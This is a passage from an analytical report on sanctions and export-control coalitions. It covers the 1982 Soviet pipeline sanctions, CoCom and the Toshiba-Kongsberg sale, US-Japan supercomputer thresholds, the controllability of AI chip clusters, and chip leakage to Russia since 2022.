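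Reagan lifted both the December and June measures in November 1982. Hansard's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* records that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher welcomed the decision and the successful end of talks in Washington on a common approach to East–West trade. The American ban had lasted less than eleven months, and its extension to foreign firms less than five. The Soviet Union completed the pipeline, and gas deliveries to France began in 1984. While the sanctions were in force, the CIA reported that they had made completing the pipeline a matter of national prestige for Soviet leaders and had given them a chance to divide the Western alliance.

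Supporters of the sanctions hoped to do more than delay one pipeline. The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) argued that the sanctions drew attention to the Soviet economy's extreme vulnerability to Western trade sanctions and to the danger of relying on Soviet energy. But the Soviet economy was vulnerable only if the West Europeans took part, and they were asked to give up far more than the Americans. Reagan had already lifted the grain embargo, so American farmers could sell to the Soviet Union while European factories were supposed to cancel their contracts. Riddle, a commentary site on Russian affairs, argues that the United States' reluctance to bear the costs undermined its credibility and doomed the sanctions.

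### Costs, institutions and backsliding

In *Coercive cooperation*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (1992) studied why countries join another country's sanctions. She used 99 cases since 1945 and four detailed case studies, including the pipeline dispute and high-technology controls on the Soviet Union. One country usually leads, and the others would prefer to let it bear the costs while they go on trading. The leader tries to change their minds with threats or promised rewards, but they have to believe it will follow through. Martin argued that a leader becomes more credible by accepting visible costs and working through an international institution, because each makes backing down more embarrassing.

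Martin's *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (1993) found that costly sanctions coincided with high levels of cooperation. The pipeline dispute fits this pattern, since the sanctions cost the United States little and no institution backed its demands. American firms lobbied heavily to weaken the sanctions, and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin took this as a sign that Congress would not have supported a trade war with Europe.

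Her dataset contains only sanctions that some country imposed, so it leaves out cases where every government waited for someone else to act first. Her predictions of how many countries will join are also imprecise. In every scenario she tabulates, the margin of error includes only one country taking part. The 99 cases are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Cooperation from other countries doesn't guarantee that sanctions will succeed. Earlier studies had found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one, which Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, set out to explain in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000). He used a dataset of sanctions from 1914 to 1990, with 110 cases in his main test. Its compilers, Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, had rated other countries' help as none, minor, modest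 or significant. Drezner used their accounts of the cases to record whether an international organisation supported the sanctions. He then compared both measures with the size of the target's concessions, controlling for the economic costs to both sides and their earlier relations.

When no organisation was involved, more cooperation went with smaller concessions from the target, a result statistically significant at the 1% level. Drezner attributes this to backsliding, in which governments join and later drop out. A target that expects this can wait, whereas a country acting alone has no partners to lose. His example is the grain embargo, during which he says the Soviet Union offered Argentina a 25% premium. He argues that Argentina's refusal to take part encouraged the other exporters to loosen their limits.

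An organisation can reduce backsliding by sharing information and reassuring members that the others are still complying. Ministers can also tell exporters at home that breaking the agreement would weaken a body their country values for other reasons. Drezner concluded that sanctions with an organisation's support are significantly more effective than sanctions by one country, but his coefficients support a weaker claim. His model gives each case a score, and a higher score means a large concession is more likely. The table shows how far each kind of coalition scores above or below a country acting alone, calculated from his coefficients.

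| Help from other countries | No organisation | Organisation supports the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

A coalition backed by an organisation does much better than a loose one, but only slightly better than a single country, and only if other countries give at least modest help. Even that advantage is uncertain, because organisations supported only 24 of the cases and only 25 had modest or significant cooperation. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) describes later work proposing that small organisations such as the European Union should secure more cooperation than the United Nations. CoCom had fewer than twenty members, so it was small by that standard.

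Drezner's result applies to sanctions meant to change a target's policy. CoCom mainly wanted to keep technology away from the Soviet Union, whether or not Soviet policy changed, so his figures on economic damage may be more relevant. In his data, sanctions cost the target an average of 1.0% of its national income when no other country helped and 3.6% when cooperation was significant. The average was still 3.3% when cooperation was significant but had no organisation's support. A loose coalition can therefore be bad at winning concessions and still impose large economic losses on its target.

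### Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg

Drezner distinguished cheating by private firms from governments dropping out, and found little evidence that cheating explained why loose coalitions failed. But a single dishonest company can seriously damage a technology embargo. In 1980 Soviet buyers wanted Japanese machines that could cut propellers quiet enough for submarines to avoid detection. No CoCom member could legally sell them. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. Each machine was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across.

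Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was selling a simpler model, which CoCom allowed, to a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. A shipyard in Leningrad had two of the machines in place by December 1983. Toshiba's own investigation found that the subsidiary's top managers had knowingly approved the sale, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

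The sales became public in 1987, after the three-year time limit for charges over the machines had passed. Japanese prosecutors could bring charges only over the later supply of parts and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. A Tokyo court fined the company $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The fine was less than 0.1% of the contract price, so on its own it would not have made the sale unprofitable, even if the company had been certain to be caught.

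Other penalties were much heavier. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Eastern bloc for a year, strengthened its export law and doubled the number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. Norway also tightened its law. In 1988 the US Congress still banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years, exempting contracts made before 30 June 1987. Japanese officials protested that punishing the company was their responsibility and that the American ban would set back their efforts against illegal exports. Unlike in the pipeline dispute, the US and Japanese governments agreed that the sales had been wrong and disagreed only about who should punish the seller.

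Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar equipment from France. The company had an interest in saying so, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Much of this machinery reached military plants. The police findings don't prove that any of these machines could do the same work as Toshiba's, so it is hard to say how much the Toshiba sale added to what Soviet shipyards could already make.

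Unlike a cargo of grain, which is soon eaten, a milling machine can produce propellers for years. Leaked machinery therefore does more harm than its dollar value suggests, and discovering the leak late does little to undo the damage.

### How much CoCom delayed the Soviet Union

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO relied on better weapons as a "force multiplier", so export controls were meant to preserve a Western lead. CoCom could therefore succeed without stopping Soviet technical progress, and the natural measure of its success is how many extra years the Soviet Union took to obtain each technology.

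The propeller machines allow a rough estimate of the delay for one item. About three years passed between the Soviet search for them in 1980 and the installation of the first two. CoCom can account for only part of that time, because machines this large take a long time to build, ship and install anyway. The controls may have caused a longer delay before 1980 by discouraging earlier attempts to buy, but that is harder to observe.

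Adding up such delays across hundreds of products is much harder, partly because the lists kept changing. CoCom loosened its controls up to 1979, which the CIA attributed to members' desire for trade, growing Soviet production of listed goods, and new suppliers outside CoCom. If members dropped items once Soviet factories could make them, the remaining items were those where the Soviet Union was furthest behind, and an estimate based on them alone would exaggerate the average lag. CoCom also would not account for all of the lag, since the Soviet planned economy was often slow to adopt even technology it already had.

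Secret sales create the opposite error, because investigators who don't know that a Soviet plant is using Western machines may credit the controls with a delay that never happened. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that one often-cited leak, France's sale of semiconductor technology to Poland, had probably already helped Soviet manufacturers.

CoCom became stricter after the invasion of Afghanistan. The National Academies reported in 1987 that the United States had persuaded its partners to stop allowing exceptions, and that the committee had received unprecedented attention from senior politicians since 1980. But the Toshiba sale took place during this period, so tighter rules did not guarantee better enforcement. Research on CoCom has also concentrated on questions other than its effectiveness. Mansfield observes that Mastanduno's and Martin's books explain how sanctioning countries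 come to cooperate and deal only peripherally with whether the sanctions work. The evidence is good enough to conclude that CoCom made some military technology slower and more expensive to obtain, but not to reliably estimate the overall delay in years.

### What replaced CoCom

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its members founded a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in July 1996 with a larger membership. According to Unbound Medicine's *Coordinating Committee on Export Controls (COCOM)*, the new body focuses on preventing the spread of weapons, whereas CoCom controlled advanced technology exports from West to East.

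Unlike CoCom, Wassenaar has no agreed target country and no weekly meeting at which one member can block another's sale. Its members agree on common lists of sensitive goods, but each decides alone whether to license an export. Changes to the lists require consensus, so Russia, a member from the start, can veto the addition of a new technology, including one that the other members want to keep from Russia.

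## Supercomputer export controls by the United States and Japan

CoCom restricted sales only to communist countries, so its rules allowed members to sell supercomputers to India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1984 the United States and Japan made a separate arrangement to cover such sales. This arrangement is the closest precedent for today's restrictions on computing power.

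### Why two countries were enough

According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, there were only a few supercomputers in the world until the early 1980s, and American firms had made almost all of them. When Japanese firms entered the market, the United States could no longer control the supply alone, but an agreement with Japan covered practically all of it. Buyers also depended on the manufacturer after delivery, because its engineers had to install and service the machines.

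*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, reports that for seven years the United States and Japan kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers and coordinated exports of those models. A new machine came under control if its speed exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 Mflops), a measure of the arithmetic that scientific programs use. Neither government published the terms. American manufacturers came to think that the licensing decisions were arbitrary and that their Japanese rivals got easier treatment.

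In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a speed limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops). This unit is used to estimate a computer's maximum speed from its hardware and is roughly comparable to Mflops. Each government had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The White House announced that the two would consult before every export to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern, and that they might refuse some applications.

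The safeguards depended on the buyer's country. Sales between the United States and Japan needed none, and close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal requirements. South Korea and Sweden had to accept a safeguards plan, and some other countries also needed a certificate from their own government. Iran and similar countries could expect a refusal. A plan could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine, software that recorded its work for later inspection, and limits on who could use it. The manufacturer's service engineers also helped monitor the machine.

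Goodman and colleagues judged that export controls on supercomputers had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of covert purchase and use. Other cases may have gone undiscovered, but supercomputers were hard to use in secret because they needed regular visits from their manufacturers.

### How the threshold rose

In 1993 the Clinton administration, under pressure from computer makers, proposed raising the limit to 2,000 Mtops. Japan would go no higher than 1,500. The United States, the larger supplier, was therefore the reluctant partner. In a later round of talks, the State Department suggested ending the accord unless Japan accepted a higher limit, according to a memo quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Japan should refuse American pressure to decontrol supercomputers*, an op-ed from a group that campaigns against weapons proliferation.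 The memo cast doubt on whether a joint regime was worth keeping if the new limit was so high that American firms would have a near monopoly above it.

From 1996 the United States sorted buyer countries into four tiers. The third tier, which included China, India, Pakistan and Russia, was for countries where Washington saw a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion. The table shows the computer speed above which a sale needed a licence. From 1996 onwards, it uses the third-tier limits. Dates from 1999 onwards are announcement dates.

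| Date | Threshold | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 100 Mflops | New models, alongside a list of named machines |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | All models |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | All models |
| January 1996 | 2,000 / 7,000 Mtops | Military / civilian buyers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 / 12,300 Mtops | Military / civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 Mtops | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 Mtops | All buyers in the tier |
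| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | All buyers in the tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | All buyers in the tier |

The limit rose 974-fold between June 1991 and January 2002, doubling about every 13 months. Officials were mostly following the market, and the 2002 figure matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, four to eight times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier. The GAO complained that the government based successive increases on what was available for sale, without clearly explaining which military uses it still hoped to prevent. By mid-2006 the United States had replaced Mtops with a new unit, weighted teraflops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

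The computers became easier to divert as they became more ordinary. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute, which later returned it. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 end-use inspections, some for computers that no longer needed a licence.

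### India and the PARAM 8000

In the 1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. Accounts differ on which model it was refused. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) names the Cray Y-MP, while others say India originally asked for a version of the older X-MP. Both could be right if India asked more than once. The United States did allow India one X-MP, which Goodman and colleagues say went to the Indian weather bureau in 1986. Its safeguards kept other Indian scientists from using it.

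India's government responded by founding the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, C-DAC had three years and 375 million rupees to build a 1,000-Mflops machine. That budget was about $27 million at the 1988 exchange rate of roughly 14 rupees to the dollar, though UNIDO gives it as about $12 million. India had no factory that could make a fast processor, so C-DAC linked many ordinary ones. It chose the transputer, a British chip that anyone could buy and that had built-in links for exchanging data with neighbouring chips.

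C-DAC delivered the first PARAM 8000, with 64 processors, in August 1991. A 256-processor version had a theoretical peak of 1,000 Mflops, so on paper the centre had met its target on time. That was about twice the peak of a two-processor Cray X-MP (about 235 Mflops per processor), but well under half that of an eight-processor Cray Y-MP (about 333 Mflops per processor).

The PARAM sustained only 100 to 200 Mflops, because its processors spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. That is close to the 160-Mflops peak of the 1976 Cray-1. Comparing sustained speed with peak speed is slightly unfair to C-DAC, since Crays also ran below their peak, but they lost much less speed on typical scientific programs. The often repeated claim that the PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the X-MP cannot be right for peak speeds, because it would put the X-MP at about 36 Mflops, less than a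 quarter of the Cray-1's speed.

The delay was therefore about three years from C-DAC's founding to a machine with a similar rating, and longer to one that was as useful. Programmers had to rewrite software for the new design, and by 1995 C-DAC employed more than a hundred of them. Hardware improved faster. The PARAM 8600 of 1992, which also used Intel processors, had a peak of 1,500 Mflops with only 64 processors.

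C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs by the mid-1990s, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. But when Cray returned to the Indian market with better machines, leading Indian institutes wanted to buy them. Even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the country's main nuclear laboratory, planned to get one. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, accused the United States of trying to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. His customers' interest in Cray suggests that they had accepted the PARAM as a partial substitute while they couldn't buy anything better.

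China and the Soviet Union had also built their own machines. China began work on a counterpart to the Cray-1 in 1978 and finished the 400-Mflops Galaxy-II in 1992. The Soviet Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s reached 94 Mflops with ten processors. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* described the Russian, Chinese and Indian computers as limited, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the third-tier countries.

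### The Stanford test of controllability

Goodman and colleagues tried to find the fastest computer that governments could no longer realistically control. They treated controllability as a matter of degree and judged it by several properties.

Size matters because a machine that needs liquid cooling and its own power supply is hard to move unnoticed. Price also matters, since it determines the number of buyers. The study put an important dividing line at about half a million dollars, below which many university and company departments could buy a computer on their own authority. Manufacturers estimated that they could keep track of anywhere from about 200 to several thousand units. Tracking is harder if the manufacturer sells through dealers or if old machines change owners.

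In 1995 buyers were quickly becoming less dependent on the manufacturer. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could start with the two-processor version, which needed no special licence, and add processors later without telling anyone. The researchers judged that such models became uncontrollable about two years after going on sale, and possibly after only one.

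They also compared American models with those built in Russia, China and India, to check whether restricted countries could get equivalent machines elsewhere. Western computers whose export could not be controlled had overtaken most, if not all, of the home-built ones. The most powerful computer a restricted buyer could easily get was therefore likely to be Western.

A sensible threshold had to be higher than the speed of the fastest computer that governments could not control and lower than the speed needed for the military work they wanted to prevent. The researchers put the lower limit at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops for mid-1995. To find the upper limit, they asked engineers for the least powerful computer that could do each military job. One group of applications began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000. The engineers' answers were partly subjective, and the study took only about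 three months. It forecast that uncontrollable computers would reach 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997, when controls would no longer be able to prevent the first group of applications.

The limits adopted in 1996 followed this advice only in part. The 7,000-Mtops limit for civilian buyers fitted the study's range, but the 2,000-Mtops limit for military buyers was less than half the speed the researchers considered controllable. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the study in 1998 in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because few applications were both vital to security and dependent on computers whose export could be controlled.

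### Clusters of ordinary computers

A cluster is a group of separate computers that share a task over a network. By 1995 anyone could build one from ordinary workstations, standard cables and free software from the internet, all hard to control. Goodman and colleagues still left clusters out of their calculation of the threshold, because the networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the internal connections of a supercomputer. Clusters handled jobs that split into independent pieces well, such as processing seismic signals, but did badly at weather forecasting, where each part of the calculation repeatedly needs results from the others. In most of the cases the study reviewed, adding computers beyond the first 8 to 12 added little speed.

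Networks and software improved quickly. In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the control system "ineffective" because it could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled computers to exceed the limit, then 28,000 Mtops.

No supplier had left the coalition, and foreign makers of complete supercomputers had taken hardly any business from it. But American and allied firms were legally selling parts that could be assembled into a substitute. In the shortfall formula from the start of the report, Q and R can both stay close to zero while D, the demand for the restricted machine, falls because the target no longer needs it. A government that watched only for defecting suppliers and smugglers would have missed this substitution.

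### AI clusters by the same test

AI chips do poorly on several parts of the Stanford test. An H100 has typically sold for $25,000 to $40,000, so a server with eight of them can cost less than the $500,000 dividing line. There are millions of advanced AI chips, thousands of times the number that manufacturers in 1995 thought they could track. Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and resellers, and a buyer can expand a cluster by adding servers without Nvidia's help.

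A large cluster is much easier to find than a single chip. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size is hard to hide from the electricity company. A thousand chips need up to only 0.7 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. Most of the world's AI computing capacity belongs to a few American companies, which leaves fewer chips to look for.

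Buyers cut off from AI chips have weaker substitutes than buyers cut off from supercomputers had in the 1990s. At that time, the personal computer and workstation markets funded the best processors, and supercomputer makers built their machines from them. A restricted buyer could get the same processors from a dealer. AI chips have since become a separate product, with circuits designed for the calculations that AI models use most. An H100 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, while a good desktop processor can perform a few trillion 32-bit ones. Matching one H100 would take several hundred desktop processors and tens of kilowatts of power, even if the processors lost no time exchanging data. In training a large model they would lose a lot of time, because the chips must communicate constantly.

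Graphics cards for video games are a closer substitute. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a sixth of the H100's speed for 16-bit calculations, and six of them cost less than one H100 at their original retail price. But each card has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and lacks the H100's fast direct links to other chips. Like the clusters of 1995, a group of gaming cards is therefore more useful for work that divides into independent pieces, such as running a small trained model for many users, than for training a large model. The United States added the RTX 4090 to its China controls in October 2023.

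China's own AI chips are a more serious alternative than desktop processors, but a coalition can hold back their production by withholding chipmaking machines and memory chips. India's transputers, by contrast, came from a market that nobody was trying to restrict.

One weakness of the supercomputer controls does apply to AI. Goodman and colleagues observed that the computing power needed for a given military task tends to fall as programmers find better methods, while the power of uncontrolled machines rises. Better training methods likewise reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI ability. A chip restriction may therefore keep its target behind the leading developers for years without stopping it from eventually reaching their current level.

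## Chip exports to Russia since 2022

The United States and Japan could control supercomputers together because hardly anyone else made them. Ordinary chips have many more makers and sellers, and Russia was buying them freely when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Nearly all the leading chip-producing economies then joined in restricting sales to Russia, but China did not.

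### The coalition and its list

The United States tightened its controls on the day Russia invaded Ukraine and extended the foreign direct product rule to cover Russia. The European Union followed a day later, and Britain acted the same month. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) lists the eventual members of the export control coalition as the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan and South Korea were slower than the Europeans to stop selling, and both reported sizeable direct exports of restricted goods until early 2023.

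The controls cover thousands of products, so the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on a shorter list for enforcement, made up of 50 customs categories of "common high-priority items". The top tier consists of integrated circuits, which are needed for guided weapons and which Russia can barely make. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, bearings, and computer-controlled machine tools. Officials chose goods that Ukraine had found in Russian weapons or that Russian factories needed to make those weapons. But the categories are broad enough to include civilian products such as smartphones.

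### Imports before and after the controls

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, used records of individual customs transactions, which are reasonably complete until the end of 2023. They found that Russia imported an average of $1.08 billion of listed goods a month from January 2021 to February 2022. This fell to $0.59 billion from March to July 2022, then recovered to $1.06 billion from August 2022 to December 2023.

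Even this comparison makes the controls look slightly more effective than they were, because Russia bought unusually large amounts in the last three months of 2021, apparently to build up stocks before the invasion. Imports averaged only $0.92 billion a month in the first nine months of that year, and they passed that level again in September 2022, seven months after the controls began.

The main change was in where the goods came from. The table breaks down their value by last place of shipment, using figures from Hilgenstock and colleagues.

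| Shipped from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition members | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Mainland China | 27.2% | 56.3% |
| Hong Kong | 14.4% | 19.3% |
| Turkey | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4% | 4.2% |
| Elsewhere | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Between 2021 and 2023, direct shipments from the coalition fell by about $6.0 billion a year and shipments from everywhere else rose by about $5.3 billion, a leakage rate of 88% in dollars. But prices rose, so Russia received fewer goods for each dollar. If everything cost 20% more than in 2021, the leakage rate drops to 54%, and if everything cost 50% more, it drops to 22%. Russia's demand was also higher in wartime, so it would probably have bought more than in 2021 if it could.

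Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, avoided part of the price problem by comparing quantities. They found that suppliers outside the coalition had fully replaced its lost sales in 73% of the high-priority product categories by 2023, but in only 37% of all sanctioned categories. Their method counts a minor category as heavily as a major one, so 73% is not a leakage rate. Even so, the gap between the two percentages is consistent with other customs studies, which also found that Russia had more trouble replacing sanctioned goods in general than high-priority ones. *Trade sanctions*, which combines customs records with company accounts, estimates that Russian imports of all sanctioned products fell 27% through 2023. Russia probably concentrated its money and effort on what its weapons factories needed.

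For later years, researchers have to rely on what other countries report selling to Russia. Using these reports, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, found that imports of listed goods were down by more than half for an extended period and had not returned to their pre-war level. The reports are incomplete, which may explain why they don't show the recovery seen in the customs records. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, Kazakhstan's figures stop in February 2024, and a preliminary comparison with the customs records suggests that China and Hong Kong account for much of the underreporting. The customs records are therefore the better guide to 2023. For 2024 and 2025, Russia bought at least as much as the reported sales show, and its imports probably fell by less than half.

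The July 2026 *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts China's share of reported sales at 75–85%. Direct sales by coalition members have almost disappeared. China's exports of all goods to Russia shrank in 2025 but grew by more than 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. That total includes cars and clothing, so it is only weak evidence of how chip exports changed.

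### Chinese substitutes and diverted Western chips

A shipment from China can be backfilling, such as a Huawei router, or diversion, such as an Intel processor resold by a Chinese trader. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) separated the two by tracing listed goods through four stages, using data for January to October 2023.

| Stage | Coalition | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
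|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters of the company behind the product | 43.9% | 41.0% | not listed |
| Place of manufacture | 20.9% | 63.1% | not listed |
| Final seller | 9.7% | 38.0% | 30.9% |
| Last place of shipment | 4.8% | 53.2% | 22.7% |

Chinese companies' products made up about two-fifths of the trade, and coalition companies' products made up slightly more. The coalition companies' share is an upper limit on diversion, because the controls allow some exemptions. For all of 2023, that share was 40.3%, or about $5 billion.

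Many of these products never pass through a coalition country. Chips from the American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices are found in almost every type of Russian weapon, yet only 7–8% of the companies' products in the Russian trade data came from American factories. Most came from factories in China, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand, where American customs officers cannot inspect them.

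Diversion matters much more for weapons than for listed goods as a whole. By the end of 2023, Ukraine had catalogued about 2,800 foreign parts from Russian weapons. Coalition companies accounted for 95% of them and Chinese companies for 4%. Some of the parts may have been in Russian warehouses before the invasion. It is unclear whether Russia kept using Western chips because Chinese ones were inadequate or because Western ones were still easy to get. Ukrainian experts who dismantled the weapons saw no clear shift towards Russian or Chinese parts, so at that point the controls had not forced a redesign.

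By 2025, the balance between backfilling and diversion varied widely by product. China supplied 95% of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. Russia had earlier bought these about equally from China and the coalition. But in two important chip categories, Hong Kong took the coalition's place. Hong Kong is mainly a re-export centre for chips, so Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that most of the goods are still Western. Hong Kong has become Russia's largest source of top-tier items, but its monthly sales barely match what the Netherlands alone used to sell.

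The value of China's sales to Russia of parts for radio, radar and display equipment fell by more than half from before the war to 2025. China's share of Russian imports of these parts still rose from 39% to 81%, because Russia's total imports of them fell even faster.

Evidence of rerouting through Central Asia and the Caucasus is mixed. EU exports to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose sharply after the controls began, and Hilgenstock and colleagues thought that much of the increase had gone on to Russia. For listed goods, the July 2026 tracker found little sign of large-scale rerouting through Russia's customs-union partners, except for network equipment. These findings are compatible because the first covers all exports. Diversion through Turkey, the Emirates or Hong Kong is harder to detect because these places import many of the same goods for legitimate trade.

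### What Russia pays

In 2025 Russia paid roughly 300% more for listed goods from China than China's other customers did. It already paid extra in 2021, but the premium grew as Russia became more dependent on China. Across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50% above the world price for most of the war, and this premium seems to have declined recently. Risinger and Hilgenstock explain that the two figures use different benchmarks and that Russia bought some high-value electronics from other countries at a small premium or even a discount.

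Other estimates fall between these two. The average price of Russia's imports rose by a factor of 2.2 for Analog Devices products and 2.6 for Texas Instruments products. Up to five middlemen could handle such a sale, each taking a margin. Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that the price of high-priority goods rose by 122%.

These numbers can reflect changes in the type and quality of goods as well as markups. The average price rises if Russian buyers switch from basic chips to advanced ones, as the weapons industry may have done, and falls if they switch to lower-quality goods. Before the invasion, goods from sanctioning countries cost on average 78% more than goods of the same type from elsewhere, so some of the replacements were probably worse. If a Russian factory pays the old price for a less reliable part, the premium doesn't include that loss of quality.

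### Secondary sanctions on banks

Ordinary sanctions restrict what a government's own firms may sell, while secondary sanctions penalise foreigners who deal with the target, even if they have broken no law at home. On 22 December 2023, President Joe Biden authorised the US Treasury to penalise foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could close their accounts at American banks, which they need for most payments in dollars. Losing those accounts would cost a large international bank far more than it could earn from Russian customers.

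Banks were an attractive place to intervene because almost every shipment requires a payment, and banks already employ staff to check customers for money laundering. Russia's imports of listed goods in 2023 involved more than a million transactions, far too many for export-control agencies to investigate.

The clearest effect was in India. Its monthly sales of one tier of electronics to Russia rose from $1–10 million in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August. In July, the deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, had reportedly sent the Indian Banks' Association a thinly veiled threat. In September the sales fell 95%, to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop to the American threat, but say that Russia and India's efforts to balance their trade may also have contributed.

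Almost all of India's boom came after the December order, so the general threat had not deterred Indian exporters or their banks. A direct warning to them seems to have worked within about two months. Malaysia's sales of bearings, optical parts and similar goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million in most months of 2025, though the cause is less clear.

China is the more important test. If its banks had begun refusing payments on a large scale, Chinese goods should have become scarcer in Russia and jumped in price. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium after the order, and China remained the dominant supplier. Funke and Wende (2025), in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia*, conclude from a three-country trade model that targeted secondary sanctions do impede Russian imports of critical technology. The trade data support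 this for India, but they are too incomplete to show how far Russia's total imports fell or how much of the Indian trade was rerouted.

### What China's membership would add

Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, estimated the effects of hypothetical coalitions for the sanctions that Western countries imposed on Russia in 2014, after its annexation of Crimea, and for the 2012 sanctions on Iran. They first estimated how much the sanctions had raised the cost of trade in each industry, then entered those costs into a model of the world economy and varied which countries took part.

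In the model, buyers choose the cheapest supplier of each product, which gives supplier *i* this share of an industry's sales to the target:

share of *i* = λᵢ(cᵢκᵢ)^−θ / Σ λₕ(cₕκₕ)^−θ.

λ is a supplier's productivity, c is its input cost, and κ is its cost of trading with the target. The sum in the denominator runs over all suppliers. Sanctions raise κ, and θ determines how readily buyers switch suppliers when relative costs change.

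Suppose the coalition and an outsider each have half the market, and sanctions double the coalition's κ. If θ is 4, the coalition's share falls to 6%, but the target's average price rises by only 17%. If θ is 1, the coalition keeps a third of the market and the average price rises by 33%. A coalition that has lost nearly all its sales to the target, as happened in Russia, may have raised the target's prices only modestly if its goods were easy to replace. The full model also lets wages and production costs adjust.

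Chowdhry and colleagues estimate that the coalition that sanctioned Russia in 2014 caused 57.8% of the economic loss Russia would have suffered if every country had applied the same measures. Coordinated enforcement made Russia's loss 12% larger than unilateral action would have, because it left fewer ways around the sanctions. If China had joined, the loss would have been about 22% larger still, or roughly 70% of the loss under worldwide sanctions. China's participation in the sanctions on Iran would have raised Iran's loss by nearly 75%.

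The coalition could also have done more without China. The 2014 measures covered only certain sectors and caused 16.3% of the loss that the same countries could have imposed through a complete trade embargo. Such an embargo would have multiplied Russia's loss by about six, while having all countries join the existing sanctions would have multiplied it by 1.7. The embargo would also have increased the coalition's own losses.

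The estimate for China is contested. Chowdhry and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Mahlstein and colleagues that used a different trade model and found that China's participation would add only slightly to Russia's loss, at a significantly higher cost to China and the coalition. Both models measure losses to the whole economy, not how many chips Russia would have gone without. The 2014 simulation probably also understates China's current importance, since China now supplies most of the listed goods.

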